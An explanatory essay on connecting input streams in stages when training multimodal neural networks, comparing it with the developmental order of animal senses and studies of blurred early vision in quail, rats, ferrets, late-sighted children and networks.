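# Connecting input streams in stages: when learning from everything at once fails, and whether order shapes values

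## What does it mean to connect inputs in stages?

Multimodal learning is learning from more than one kind of input, such as sight and sound, or images and text. Each source of input is called a stream, or a modality in the technical literature. A developing animal's senses do not all start working at once. Engineers who build artificial learners can choose to train on all streams together from the first step (joint training) or to hold something back until some learning has taken place (staged training).

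For years, most developers of vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, connected the two inputs in stages. They finished training a language model on text alone, then continued its training with images. By 2026 several developers had switched to mixing text and images from the start. Neither approach rests on settled theory. Joint training sometimes produces a learner that does worse than one trained on a single stream, but delaying a stream can leave a deficit that later experience does not repair. Whether the order of learning shapes what a system values or pursues is a separate question with much thinner evidence, and results about perception do not answer it.

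### One error signal for every stream

Suppose a neural network has to name the event in short video clips with sound, such as a dog barking or someone chopping wood. The network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers, called weights. In a common design, one part (the picture encoder) turns the frames into a list of numbers, another part (the sound encoder) does the same for the audio, and a final part combines the two lists and scores the possible labels. Those lists are representations, the internal features that the network computes from its input and uses for its task. The network has to learn these features during training because nobody writes them by hand.

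It does so by gradient descent. After a batch of clips, the training program compares the network's answers with the correct labels and boils the mismatch down to one number, the loss *L*. It then works out how *L* would change if each weight *w* changed slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

w(new) = w(old) − η · ∂L/∂w

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. *Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) analyses this arrangement mathematically. Each stream has its own encoder, the encoders' features are added together, and one loss trains the whole network, so the picture encoder has no separate loss for how well it handles pictures.

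A toy case makes the consequence visible. Let the sound supply one number *s*, the picture one number *p*, and let the network's guess be ŷ = u·s + v·p. If the loss is half the squared error, a single step changes the two weights by

Δu = η (y − ŷ) s  and  Δv = η (y − ŷ) p

The same leftover error, y − ŷ, appears in both. Once the bark alone brings the guess close to the truth, little error remains and *v* hardly changes, even if the picture would have worked just as well. If *p* is scaled to zero mean and unit variance, the average change in *v* over many clips is proportional to E[yp] − u·E[sp] − v, where E is the average. So the weight on sound affects how the model learns from the picture through E[sp], the correlation between the streams.

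If the inputs are uncorrelated, a network with one layer of weights learns from each sensor independently, so switching off one doesn't change how it learns from the others. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2022) uses this case as its baseline, then adds a second layer of weights, which the sensors share. The deeper network can compute the same functions as the shallow one, but it no longer learns from each sensor independently, and disabling one can hold back its learning from another.

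### Four procedures that go by the name of staging

The simplest form of staging adds a whole stream later. The clip-labelling network would first train on sound alone, then on sound and pictures together. The moment when the new stream is added is its connection time.

Another form of staging supplies every stream from the start but degrades one of them at first. Kleinman and colleagues fed the two halves of each image into separate pathways of a network and blurred one half for the first part of training. They then trained the network on clear images for another 180 epochs (passes through the training data). They were looking for a critical period, an early stage in which a disturbance does damage that later normal experience does not undo. Other researchers degrade early input in the hope that it will help.

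A curriculum changes the order of the examples or tasks but not the streams or their quality. For example, a model might train on clean recordings of single barks before crowded street scenes. Some experiments mix this kind of staging with adding a stream. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2026) divided training into blocks of text, image description and image generation, and tried all six orders. Moving from text to description adds a stream, whereas moving from description to generation changes only the task.

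Finally, engineers can freeze part of a network, holding its weights constant while gradient descent changes the rest. *LoopVL* (2026) describes a typical sequence. The developers first froze a language model and an image encoder that they had already trained, and trained only the interface between them. They then trained the language model and the interface together, keeping the encoder frozen.

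Whether to freeze a component is a separate choice from when to connect it. In *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), text and images are mixed from the first step of pretraining, the long opening phase on general data. But the image encoder comes already trained from another model and stays frozen while the language side adapts to it. The data is therefore "joint from the start", but it would be misleading to describe the learning that way, because the encoder had learned to process images before any text arrived.

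### When the streams connect, and where

Connection time is part of the training schedule, whereas fusion depth, the number of layers that process the streams separately before they meet, is part of the network's wiring. The clip-labelling network could combine sound and picture at the raw input or only at the final classifier. With either design, it could receive both streams from the first training step or one of them later.

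The literature uses "early fusion" and "late fusion" for both depth in the network and time in training. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) use the terms for depth. Their early-fusion models pass text and raw image patches through a single network with almost no stream-specific parts, and their late-fusion models process images in a separate encoder first. They trained both kinds from scratch on all streams at once, so connection time did not vary. In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) use the terms for time. Early fusion includes images in the training data from the first step, and late fusion adds them after a text-only phase.

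Every model in the Liew study has a separate, pretrained image encoder, so the models that Liew and colleagues call early fusion have the wiring that Shukor and colleagues call late fusion. Both groups broadly favour "early fusion", but their results answer different questions, so one does not confirm the other.

*What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* (2026) uses "late fusion" in another sense, to mean training a separate classifier for each stream and then training another on their output probabilities. The streams therefore join deep in the model, and training happens in stages. It is safest to ignore the label and check what the experimenters varied.

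The depth at which streams join also limits what a network can learn under any training schedule. *Progressive Fusion for Multimodal Integration* (2022) gives a small linear example in which joining the streams in a later layer amounts to setting the cross-terms of a weight matrix to zero. The late-joining network therefore cannot compute some functions that the early-joining one can. If a late-joining network fails to combine sight and sound for this reason, changing when the streams are connected during training will not fix it.

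### Four ways for joint training to fail

A learner trained on several streams jointly can do worse than the best single-stream learner. In *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) trained networks on Kinetics, a collection of videos showing 400 human actions. A network trained on video frames alone reached 72.6 percent accuracy. Adding sound lowered accuracy to 71.4 percent, and adding both sound and optical flow (the apparent motion between frames) lowered it to 70.0 percent. In principle, the joint network could have matched the frames-only network by ignoring the extra streams, but training did not find that solution.

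Merely failing to beat the best single stream is weaker evidence of a training problem. In *When to Align, When to Predict*, Van Assel, Regev and colleagues (2026) studied two common objectives, one that matches the representations of paired streams and one that predicts one stream from the other. They identify datasets on which neither can improve on the stronger stream alone. Some tasks also have no single-stream baseline to compare against. Wang and colleagues point out that judging whether sound and picture are synchronized requires both.

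A joint learner may instead ignore a stream. The usual check is to take the encoders out after training and fit a simple classifier on each. *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning* (2023) reports such a check on VGG-Sound, a set of video clips with sound. After one common form of joint training, the classifier on the picture encoder reached 15.56 percent accuracy and the one on the sound encoder reached 43.44 percent. This gap does not establish neglect, because pictures may reveal less about the labels than sound does. A better test compares each encoder with one trained on the same stream alone.

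*Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) gives an example of joint training failing on an artificial three-stream version of a standard image collection. In the most lopsided setting, the encoder for the strongest stream reached 2.6 percent accuracy after joint training, against 74.4 percent for a network trained on that stream alone. The other two encoders were also in single figures, apparently because the joint network's training loss reached zero before any encoder had learned useful features. Joint training can also harm only one stream. *Understanding and Overcoming Cross-modal Fusion Bias in Multimodal Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes colour and depth images that each train well alone, but one suppresses the other when they are trained together. Researchers call this modality competition.

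A learner with two good encoders can still miss synergistic information, which exists only in the combination of streams. Kleinman and colleagues give the example of a random-dot stereogram, in which each eye sees a field of dots and neither view alone contains the depth information. Similarly, the clip-labelling network would have to compare the sound with the movement of the dog's jaw to tell whether a bark comes from the dog in view or from another off camera. Exposing a failure to learn such information requires a task that neither stream can solve alone. Testing each encoder separately cannot expose it, and ordinary accuracy may not either if each stream alone is enough for most of the test.

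In the mildest failure, joint training only slows learning. Kleinman and colleagues saw this in their deep linear networks, which passed through a poor arrangement early on, later discarded it and reached the best solution. Their ordinary non-linear networks did not recover in this way. A delay and a permanent deficit can look identical at a single stopping point, so an experimenter has to keep training or estimate how much more data would close the gap. Liew and colleagues estimated that their 300-million-parameter model, if trained with images from the start, would need roughly 39 billion extra tokens (the small units into which a model's input is cut) of captioned images to match the late-start model's loss on captions. For a model with a billion parameters, the estimate was about 23 billion. These estimates suggest that more data could close the gap, but the amounts are large compared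 with the total budget of 56 billion tokens.

### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

An experiment to test whether connection time matters would ideally change only that. But changing when a stream is connected can also change the total amount of data, the amount from each stream, the learning-rate schedule, and the mixture of streams in the last phase of training. The final mixture matters because a network tends to perform best on the kind of data it was trained on most recently.

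For a stream added partway, these cannot all stay put. Let *T* be the total number of tokens, *D* the number that pass before images arrive, and *R* the share of images in the mixture from then on, assumed constant. The number of image tokens is

V = R (T − D)

Any change in *D* forces a change in at least one of *V*, *R* and *T*. In *Kimi K2.5*, a report on a Moonshot AI model, the Kimi Team (2026) kept the text and image totals fixed and introduced images at 0, 50 or 80 percent of the way through training. The image share after that point therefore had to rise from 10 to 20 to 50 percent. Liew and colleagues also fixed the totals, and their image share rose from 45 to 100 percent, so the model that started images latest finished training on captioned images with no plain text. Its collapse on text tests reflects the lack of plain text at the end of training at least as much as the late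 start.

Han and colleagues instead let the amount of image data vary in their main timing experiment. They kept the total at a trillion tokens and the later mixture at half text and half images, so as the text-only phase grew from nothing to 800 billion tokens, image data fell from 500 billion tokens to 100 billion. Models that started on images later did worse on vision, but they had also seen fewer images, with the last to start seeing a fifth as much image data as the first. In a follow-up, every model received the same 200 billion tokens of mixed training after text-only phases of different lengths, which equalised the image data but let the total vary. Both designs are reasonable, and agreement between them is stronger evidence than either result alone.

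The learning-rate schedule also matters, though it is easier to overlook. Engineers usually raise the learning rate briefly at the start of training and then lower it over the run, so a stream added late changes the weights in smaller steps unless someone raises the rate again. In *Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?*, Keh, Mercat and colleagues (2025) added images to a language model at several points in its text training. Results improved as the starting point moved later, up to 80 percent of the way through, but dropped when images were added after text training had finished. The runs that started between 20 and 80 percent continued the existing schedule, while the run from the finished model needed a fresh increase in the rate. Keh and colleagues acknowledge that this difference could affect the result. The models had also read different amounts of text before their first image,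 from 860 billion tokens at 20 percent to 3.44 trillion at 80 percent.

Even a well-controlled experiment in which a staged procedure beats a joint one shows only that staging helped under the conditions tested. Showing that staging is necessary would require ruling out every joint procedure, including those with a different loss, wiring or schedule, and a single successful joint run would refute the claim. The same standard applies in the other direction. Han and colleagues write of the "necessity" of early unification, but their comparisons show an advantage for it in their settings and leave open whether a model unified later could catch up with more image data or a better schedule. In *NextFlow* (2026), the choice made little difference. Its developers fitted a new image component to a language model in two ways, training the connecting part before the output layer or training both at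 once. The two versions performed comparably after identical fine-tuning, and the developers kept the joint version because it was simpler.

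## In what order do the senses begin to work, and what happens when the order is disturbed?

In birds and mammals the senses begin to work one after another, in an order that barely varies between species. Touch and balance come first, then smell and taste, then hearing, and finally vision. Gilbert Gottlieb set out this sequence in 1971, and later reviewers differ only over whether touch or balance comes first. *The Integrated Development of Sensory Organization* (Lickliter, 2011) lists touch first, and *The Effects of Early Eyelid Opening on the Development of Intersensory Relationships* (Kenny, 1984) lists balance first.

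Across species, the timetable varies much more than the order. A quail chick hatches with all its senses working, and a human baby can hear before birth, but rats, cats and ferrets go through much of the sequence after birth. A newborn rat uses touch and warmth to huddle with its littermates, then comes to rely mainly on smell between about 10 and 15 days of age. A rat's eyelids open at 13 to 15 days, and a ferret's at 30 to 35.

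But vision starts before the eyes open. Rat pups move away from light at 6 days, and light evokes an electrical response in their brains starting at 8 to 10 days. In kittens, that response appears 2 or 3 days after birth but takes until about 30 days to mature. Griswold and Van Hooser (2025), in *Premature vision drives aberrant development of response properties in primary visual cortex*, point out that some coarse pattern information gets through a ferret's closed lids and drives its visual cortex. Closed eyelids therefore weaken and blur visual input without blocking it, and opening them early makes that input stronger and sharper.

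### Why a late start might protect the earlier senses

Developmental psychologists usually regarded an infant's limited senses as handicaps to overcome. In *Limitations on input as a basis for neural organization and perceptual development*, Turkewitz and Kenny (1982) proposed that the limits are useful. They started from Gottlieb's sequence and added the assumption that developing senses compete for control of the animal's behaviour and for connections in its brain. A sense that has just begun to work would be easy to displace. If vision contributes little while smell is becoming organised, smell can develop without interference. Vision can then build on associations that the animal has already formed through its older senses, according to Baran's (2017) summary of the theory in *Sensitive Periods, Vasotocin-Family Peptides, and the Evolution and Development of Social Behavior*.

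Some evidence for competition already existed. In 1974 Turkewitz and two colleagues clipped the whiskers of kittens and put them on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just below one half and far below the other. Kittens with whiskers can feel the solid glass, and they showed no preference for the shallow side until they were about 31 days old. The clipped kittens preferred it at 27 days. Another researcher cut the pathway for smell in hamster pups, and they kept seeking warmth at an age when smell would normally have taken over.

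Both results suggest that one sense can hold another back from guiding behaviour. But neither shows that this competition does harm, since the clipped kittens just used their eyes sooner. Kenny cites a human result that comes closer to showing harm. Six-month-old infants who had only looked at an object later recognised it by sight, while infants who had looked at it and handled it at the same time showed no sign of recognising it. The senses may have been competing, or infants may just spend less time studying how an object looks when they are holding it.

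A direct test of the theory has to bring a later sense forward and check whether an earlier one suffers.

### Quail embryos that see before hatching

Bobwhite quail suit this test because an experimenter can remove the top of the shell and show the embryo patterned light, which it would not normally see until it hatched. The normal timetable after hatching is also clear. *Effects of early and delayed visual experience on intersensory development* (Banker and Lickliter, 1993) reports that chicks reared with other chicks can choose a hen by sound alone during their first two days. By the third day they need to see her as well.

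Chicks that had seen patterned light as embryos needed both sight and sound at a younger age than normal chicks. In *Premature visual experience facilitates visual responsiveness in bobwhite quail neonates*, Lickliter then checked whether their response to sound had weakened or they had gained a response to sight. He found no loss in their response to sound just after hatching, and they began to respond to visual cues sooner.

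This seems to conflict with Lickliter's later review, which describes early light as interfering with hearing, on the grounds that exposed chicks lacked the usual untaught preference for their own species' maternal call. The two accounts may be compatible, because a chick that already needs to see a hen may not choose her by her call alone, even if it hears perfectly well. If so, what the review calls interference in this test is largely the same acceleration.

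Learning experiments give the competition theory better support. Lickliter and Hellewell (1992), in *Contextual determinants of auditory learning in bobwhite quail embryos and hatchlings*, played embryos the call of one hen, which they learned and remembered for at least 24 hours. *The Development of Infant Intersensory Perception* (Lickliter and Bahrick, 2000) reports that embryos that also saw patterned light while hearing the call did not learn it. Gottlieb and two colleagues found a similar result in ducklings. These birds failed to learn a call they could normally learn, apparently because vision, which develops after hearing, had become active too soon.

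But light also adds to the total amount of stimulation, which could explain the failure without any competition between sight and hearing. *The effects of augmented prenatal visual stimulation on postnatal perceptual responsiveness* shows that the amount matters. When embryos received more light, the acceleration turned into a delay. The chicks relied on the hen's call for longer than normal, did not respond to the sight of her at the usual age, and had failed to learn an individual call in the egg.

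A related possibility is that the extra input over-arouses the embryo. *Modified Prenatal Sensory Stimulation Influences Postnatal Behavioral and Perceptual Responsiveness* describes more activity in embryos exposed to light and sound together than in embryos exposed to sound alone or given no extra stimulation. Baran mentions an experiment in which researchers changed arousal chemically by injecting quail embryos with norepinephrine when no suitable sound was playing. This disrupted the preference for a familiar maternal call, so a badly timed change in arousal may be enough to disrupt this kind of learning.

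The result that most limits the theory comes from embryos that received light and sound in time with each other. In *Intersensory redundancy facilitates prenatal perceptual learning in bobwhite quail (Colinus virginianus) embryos*, Lickliter, Bahrick and Honeycutt (2002) exposed one group to a maternal call alone, a second to the call with patterned light out of time with it, and a third to the call with light in synchrony. A day after hatching, the chicks chose between the familiar call and a new one. The synchronised group had learned the call four times faster than the group that heard it alone, while the unsynchronised group showed no evidence of having learned it.

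In a follow-up, *Intersensory redundancy enhances memory in bobwhite quail embryos*, Lickliter, Bahrick and Honeycutt (2004) found that chicks given synchronised exposure as embryos still preferred the familiar call at 72 and 96 hours of age, after a brief reminder the day before. They concluded that the birds remember a synchronised call longer, and recover the memory more easily, than a call they have only heard.

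In the 2002 experiment, both groups that received light received it earlier than they would in normal development. If early vision were harmful in itself, both should have done worse than the group with sound alone. Lickliter and Bahrick attribute the difference between the two light groups to attention. A rhythm stands out when two streams carry it at the same moment, so the young animal learns it sooner. If the streams are out of step, nothing links them and one distracts from the other. On this account, a learner with little spare capacity can benefit from two streams at once if they match in rhythm and timing.

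Most of these experiments come from a single research group, with Gottlieb's ducklings the main independent check.

### Opening the eyes of rats and ferrets

Kenny tested the theory on rats for her doctoral dissertation, which Turkewitz supervised. She paired littermates of the same sex and similar weight and anaesthetised both on day 7. She cut open the eyelids of one pup in each pair, about a week before they would normally open. The control pups received the same handling and ointment but no operation, because no comparable sham surgery seemed available, so any effect could come partly from the surgery.

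She first measured homing, a pup's ability to find its way back to the nest corner of its cage. Eighteen pairs took three two-minute trials every other day from day 6 to day 20. The control pups improved until day 14 and then homed less often, as young rats normally do when they begin to explore. The pups whose eyes had been opened early kept improving, and by day 20 they ended 80 percent of their trials in the nest corner. The two groups were equally active, so inactivity does not explain the difference.

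The nest corner was easy to see in this first experiment because Kenny had swept the remaining wood shavings into it. She repeated the test on 19 new pairs with the loose shavings removed and only the smell of the nest left in the cage floor. This time, homing rose and then declined in the normal way in both groups. The pups with early-opened eyes had apparently been steering by sight at an age when their littermates had stopped going home. Early vision had changed which sense guided the pups, but as far as this test could detect, it hadn't damaged their ability to find the nest by smell.

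The groups also differed temporarily on the visual cliff. Control pups favoured the shallow side only on day 16, about when their eyes had finished opening. The early-opened pups favoured the deep side on day 14, with 67 percent of their descents, and did not favour the shallow side until day 20. By day 30 neither group had a preference. Kenny then trained some of the animals as adults on tasks that required attending to a light and a sound together. Both groups learned equally fast and reached the same level. The tasks may have been too easy to reveal a difference, as she suspected, but her results show no sign of lasting harm.

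A separate rat experiment, reviewed by Griswold and Van Hooser, suggests that balance between inputs can matter more than timing. Opening one eye a week early made rats less likely to turn towards things on that side, but opening both eyes early had no such effect.

Griswold and Van Hooser's own experiment on ferrets is much better evidence of a lasting change. They opened one or both eyes when the ferrets were 25 days old, at least five days early, and let control animals' eyes open naturally. Between days 25 and 28, every ferret spent two hours a day awake in the laboratory, which gave the early-opened animals about eight hours of deliberate visual exposure. The ferrets were then left alone for about a month. When they were 55 to 68 days old, an age when most visual properties have normally matured, the experimenters recorded from cells in primary visual cortex while showing the animals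 moving stripes.

The clearest changes were in how cells responded to the rate at which stripes passed. Cells in a normal ferret respond best to a certain rate and weakly to very slow stripes. The response to the slowest stripes averaged 20 percent of a cell's maximum in control animals and 35 percent in cells served by a single early-opened eye. It averaged 33 percent where both eyes had opened early, but that group had so few animals that the difference from controls was not statistically significant. The cells also responded to a wider range of rates, which could make it harder for the animal to judge how fast something is moving, but Griswold and Van Hooser did not test the ferrets' behaviour.

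After early eye opening, cells were also more active in front of a blank grey screen. Control cells fired 2.6 times a second on average, while cells served by an early-opened eye fired 6.6 times a second, whether one eye or both had opened early. The highest rate, 11.1 times a second, came from cells served by the eye that had opened on time in animals whose other eye had opened early, so the disturbance spread beyond the pathway that had received the early input. Griswold and Van Hooser suggest that the mechanisms that normally hold firing rates steady may not yet be working at day 25.

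Other properties hardly changed. The cells' preference for fine or coarse stripes was close to normal, and their selectivity for the angle of the stripes rose slightly, from 0.42 to between 0.52 and 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. NeuroBriefs' *Eyes Opening Too Early Scrambles the Visual Brain's Development* (2026) reported that the neurons had failed to learn to respond properly to edges at certain angles, nearly the opposite of what Griswold and Van Hooser measured. The sample size is also unclear, because Griswold and Van Hooser list 17 ferrets with one eye opened early, 4 with both opened early and 11 controls, which makes 32, but give the total as 27.

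Very premature babies are a natural but badly controlled version of this experiment. They see patterned light and hear unmuffled sound weeks before they otherwise would, and they lose the touch and movement they would have had in the womb. Griswold and Van Hooser cite studies in which such children were worse at perceiving motion later in life, even when the researchers left out children with known brain or eye damage. Early light may contribute to this, but prematurity changes too many other things for these studies to isolate the effect of light. Extra stimulation can help these babies when it replaces something they have lost. Lickliter and Bahrick mention a trial in which premature infants who received regular gentle stroking gained weight faster and left hospital sooner.

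### Activity before input

A sense that starts late shows activity before it begins to work. Well before the eyes open, retinal cells begin to fire without any light, and the firing spreads across the retina in a pattern called retinal waves. Dooley and van der Heijden (2024), in *More Than a Small Brain*, describe similar waves in the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that detects sound. They add that sleeping infants' limbs twitch, which activates the sensors that detect the position of muscles and joints.

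Waves can organise a circuit because they carry information about position. During a wave, neighbouring cells in the retina fire at nearly the same moment and distant cells fire at different times. If a connection between two brain cells grows stronger when both are active together, signals from neighbouring parts of the retina will tend to reach the same target cells, and a rough map of the visual field can form before the animal has seen anything. When experimenters disrupt or eliminate the waves, the wiring of the visual system changes greatly.

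Much still depends on experience after this preparation. In a *Neuron* paper summarised in Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Learns to See*, David Fitzpatrick's group at the Max Planck Society studied the visual cortex before and after animals had used their eyes. Before any visual experience, cells within patches of the cortex already fired together. But the incoming signals did not match the patches, so cells that signalled horizontal lines might be active along with a patch specialised for vertical ones. The signals and patches matched only after the animals had begun to see.

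Retinal waves also help to separate vision from touch. In *Input-dependent segregation of visual and somatosensory circuits in the mouse superior colliculus* (2022), Guillamón-Vivancos, Aníbal-Martínez and colleagues stimulated the whisker pads of mouse embryos on the last day of gestation. The touch area of the cortex responded, and so did the visual areas on both sides of the brain. After birth, the visual response disappeared. The researchers traced the mixing to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure through which both senses pass signals. When they blocked the earliest (stage I) retinal waves, touch and vision stayed mixed after birth, and the visual system developed defects in its spatial layout.

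The press release reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Touch and Sight Are Linked Before Birth* states that any delay in this separation disorganises visual circuits into adult life. In their abstract, Guillamón-Vivancos and colleagues report the defects but do not claim that they last into adulthood.

In the mice, touch and vision start out mixed, and activity from the visual side separates them. Keeping vision completely silent to protect touch would have left the two mixed for longer. This fits poorly with a simple picture in which each sense develops alone and joins the others later. Lickliter and Bahrick had already collected evidence that newborn brains are in some ways more multisensory than adult ones. In the rat hypothalamus, for example, more kinds of sensory input can activate a single cell at 5 days of age than at 15.

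Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain, argues that retinal waves carry far too little information to be compared to pretraining, with the brain practising on synthetic data until real images arrive. The waves could convey only a tiny fraction of what an adult brain contains, and a newborn still has to learn about objects and language from real experience. He thinks the waves may just shorten development by a few days, or may have some other role.

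This objection is strong against the idea that retinal waves explain why brains need less data than artificial networks, but weaker against the claim that the waves are needed to set up the circuits. A signal that carries few bits can still determine which of two senses controls a pathway, as seems to happen in the mouse colliculus. Byrnes also accepts that an animal deprived of its waves might well develop badly. A defender of the pretraining comparison could add that the waves change as the animal develops, so they can suit each stage of a growing circuit in a way that the outside world cannot. Testing this would require replacing the waves with natural images for the same period and comparing the results, which would be very difficult because the retina generates the waves by itself.

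### Does staged development show that learning needs stages?

The order of the senses could have nothing to do with learning. An embryo cannot build every organ at once, and an eye and its share of the brain may take longer to finish than the nerve endings in skin. There is also little to see in an egg, a womb or a ferret's nest, so an animal loses almost nothing if vision comes last. Growth constraints would produce the same order even if learning from all the senses at once worked well. Many species share this order, but they could have inherited a common plan of growth, so the similarity doesn't help to decide between the explanations.

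Disturbing the order is a better test, but any resulting damage is weaker evidence than it seems. Once late vision had evolved, for whatever reason, other parts of development could come to depend on it. Griswold and Van Hooser opened the ferrets' eyes at an age when the inhibitory circuits of the cortex were still changing. Early vision may have been harmful because those circuits developed on a timetable suited to late vision, much as an artificial network might do badly with early images if its training schedule had been tuned for late ones.

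Some vertebrates manage without the delay. Griswold and Van Hooser note that tadpoles and zebrafish have transparent eyelids and receive patterned vision from very early stages. These animals show that not every visual system has to develop behind closed lids, but their brains are much smaller than ferrets' brains, and they don't settle whether mammals need the delay.

In the experiment that comes closest to isolating the effect of timing, quail embryos received extra touch and movement. Lickliter reports that embryos stimulated just as their hearing began to work did not later learn a maternal call, but those stimulated after hearing had started learned it normally. Both groups received the same type and amount of stimulation, so the difference must come from its timing.

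This is good evidence that a sense can be vulnerable as it begins to work. But Turkewitz and Kenny argue mainly for protecting older senses from newer ones. Here an older sense disturbed a newer one, so delaying vision would not have helped these embryos. The same disturbance also did not appear for sight. Extra touch and movement when vision began did not change the chicks' response to the sight of a hen, and the same stimulation a little later strengthened that response.

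## Does starting with poor input help a learner?

Human babies can see from birth, but not well. A newborn's acuity is roughly 20/850, so a baby has to be within 20 feet of a pattern that an adult with normal sight could make out from 850 feet. Colour vision is also weak at first, but *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* (Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr, 2023) cites evidence that infants distinguish hues about as well as adults by 4 to 6 months. Acuity approaches adult levels between 6 and 12 months and keeps improving until about the age of 3. Hearing is also limited at first, because the fluid in the womb lets through mainly low frequencies.

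Turkewitz and Kenny argued that a late start for one sense can protect the others. Pawan Sinha's laboratory at MIT applies similar reasoning to the quality of input within a single sense. Its hypothesis, adaptive initial degradation, is that poor early input pushes a learner towards features it might never acquire if it began with good input, and that these features remain useful when the input improves.

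Researchers usually imitate a newborn's acuity with Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. If σ is the width of that average in pixels, the blur multiplies the contrast of stripes that repeat every *P* pixels by

exp(−2π²σ² / P²)

Blurring with σ = 4, a common choice in these experiments, removes more than 99 percent of the contrast from stripes that repeat every 8 pixels, but only about 27 percent from stripes that repeat every 32 pixels. A unit that takes in only a few neighbouring pixels then has little to learn from, so gradient descent has to reduce the error through units that respond to patterns covering more of the image (those with larger receptive fields). Similarly, greyscale images force a network to use differences in brightness, and muffled sound, which changes slowly, favours features that span longer stretches of time.

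A network that starts with sharp images is under no such pressure and may reduce its error by using fine local detail before it learns anything broader.

Many of the experiments don't compare staged training with training on the same blurred and sharp images mixed together. Without that comparison, they can't show that the order matters, because a network that has trained on blurred images will usually do better on blurred images, whatever the order of training.

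### Children who gained sight late

Children born with dense cataracts in both eyes, and treated years later, miss most of the blurry vision that newborns start with. Their retinas have matured by then, so their vision soon after surgery is sharper than a newborn's, though still below normal. They later have trouble with configural face judgements, which depend on the spacing of the eyes, nose and mouth, but do better when faces differ in the shape of a single feature. The usual explanation is that they missed a critical period for learning faces. Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018), in *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, proposed instead that their vision was too sharp when they began to use it.

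Researchers at Project Prakash, a programme Sinha started in 2005 to find and treat blind children in India, tested this proposal on 36 patients who had been blind since infancy and had surgery at an average age of almost 12. The researchers divided them into two groups by their acuity before surgery. One group had acuity worse than 20/850, with little or no pattern vision. The other saw at least as well as a newborn, though the best reached only about 20/400. Three or more years after surgery, the two groups had similar acuity.

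The patients took two kinds of memory test. In one, they memorised eight faces or eight flowers and then picked the familiar picture from each of 24 pairs. In the other, they studied a face or a bicycle from three angles and then picked it out from three pictures. Sighted children of similar ages took the same tests wearing goggles that reduced their acuity to 20/200 or 20/500, which showed how much of the patients' difficulty could come from blurred sight during the tests.

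Before surgery, the group with almost no pattern vision scored at or near chance on everything. Three or more years later, these patients had improved on flowers and bicycles (p = 0.004 and p < 0.001) but not on faces (p = 0.75 and p = 0.62). Their acuity averaged 20/178, and on objects they did not differ significantly from sighted children in the 20/200 goggles. On faces they did worse than those children in both tests (p = 0.002 and p = 0.005). The patients who had seen blurrily before surgery improved on both faces and objects, although they had started out no better at faces than the first group.

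The hypothesis predicts this pattern, but the evidence that the two groups differ is weak. The researchers directly compared how the groups' face and object scores changed over time and found no significant difference. They think the samples, which were small and varied from test to test, were probably inadequate to detect one. The contrast is based on separate before-and-after comparisons, which the researchers did not correct for the number of tests.

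The second group also had years of pattern vision that the first group lacked, so their better results fit equally well with a critical period in which the brain must receive some patterned light, however blurred. Maurer and Lewis (2013) take a similar view in *Sensitive Periods in Visual Development*, arguing that the coarse, high-contrast patterns newborns can see prepare the visual system for expert face processing later on. They attribute the harm to missing those patterns, whereas Sinha attributes it to getting sharp vision first. Blurring a child's sight temporarily, starting at surgery, could help distinguish the two explanations, and the Prakash researchers raise it as a possible treatment.

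Blurred, colourless vision seems to be enough for people to develop high-level visual abilities such as reading and recognising faces. *Intact high-level visual functions in congenital rod-monochromacy* describes people with a rare inherited condition who have relied since birth on rods, the retinal cells that work in dim light. They see no colour, and their acuity is between about 20/200 and 20/330. On tests of these abilities, they did about as well as sighted people did in dim light. But they never move on to sharp vision, so their results don't show whether a blurred start is better than a sharp one.

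The evidence about colour is more disputed. *Impact of early visual experience on later usage of color cues* (2024) compares 10 children who gained sight late with sighted children of the same age. According to MIT News' *Study explains why the brain can robustly recognize images, even without color*, converting pictures to greyscale did not affect how well the sighted children recognised objects but significantly lowered the late-sighted children's scores. Sinha's group suggested that children whose sight begins with rich colour come to depend on it too much.

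In *No evidence that late-sighted individuals rely more on color for object recognition*, Wallis and Martin (2025) reanalysed the data and reached a different conclusion. Some of the sighted children scored at or near 100 percent, so colour could barely improve their scores. A rise from 50 to 55 percent and a rise from 94 to 99 percent are both five percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.2 and the second by more than 6. When Wallis and Martin analysed the odds, they found no sign that colour helped the late-sighted children more. The data were between 3 and 33 times as probable under a model in which colour helped both groups equally.

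In an earlier draft, Wallis and Martin add that everyone saw the greyscale pictures first, so practice could explain some of the improvement with colour. In the later version, they say the answer depends on which statistical model suits the data. Odds seem the better choice when scores bunch at the top of the scale, but we would learn more from a harder test than from reanalysing the data from 10 patients again.

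### Blurred first, or blurred and sharp together?

The 2018 study also trained neural networks to recognise faces. *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima* (Katzhendler and Weinshall, 2019) repeated that experiment with the same four training orders, each lasting 500 epochs. One network saw only sharp images and another only blurred ones. The other two switched halfway, from blurred to sharp or from sharp to blurred.

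Vogelsang and colleagues found that starting with blurred images produced larger receptive fields and better recognition across a range of resolutions. Katzhendler and Weinshall agreed that the blurred-to-sharp network had the best combined accuracy of the four over all levels of blur. However, the network trained only on sharp images did better on sharp images.

They then trained a network on a mix of blurred and sharp versions of every image, in random order, for the same number of training steps as the others. It beat the blurred-to-sharp network at every level of blur. They also gave two networks the same 500 epochs of mixed training, but first trained one of them on blurred images for 250 epochs. That network ended up less accurate despite the extra training. Katzhendler and Weinshall suspect that the blurred phase left its weights in a poor starting position for the mixed training.

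The larger receptive fields brought no advantage either. Katzhendler and Weinshall tested them by fitting a simple classifier to each network's learned features for new tasks. Features from the sharp-only network worked better for recognising unfamiliar faces and indoor scenes, where wide features should have helped. With milder blur early in training, the gap on faces shrank but did not reverse.

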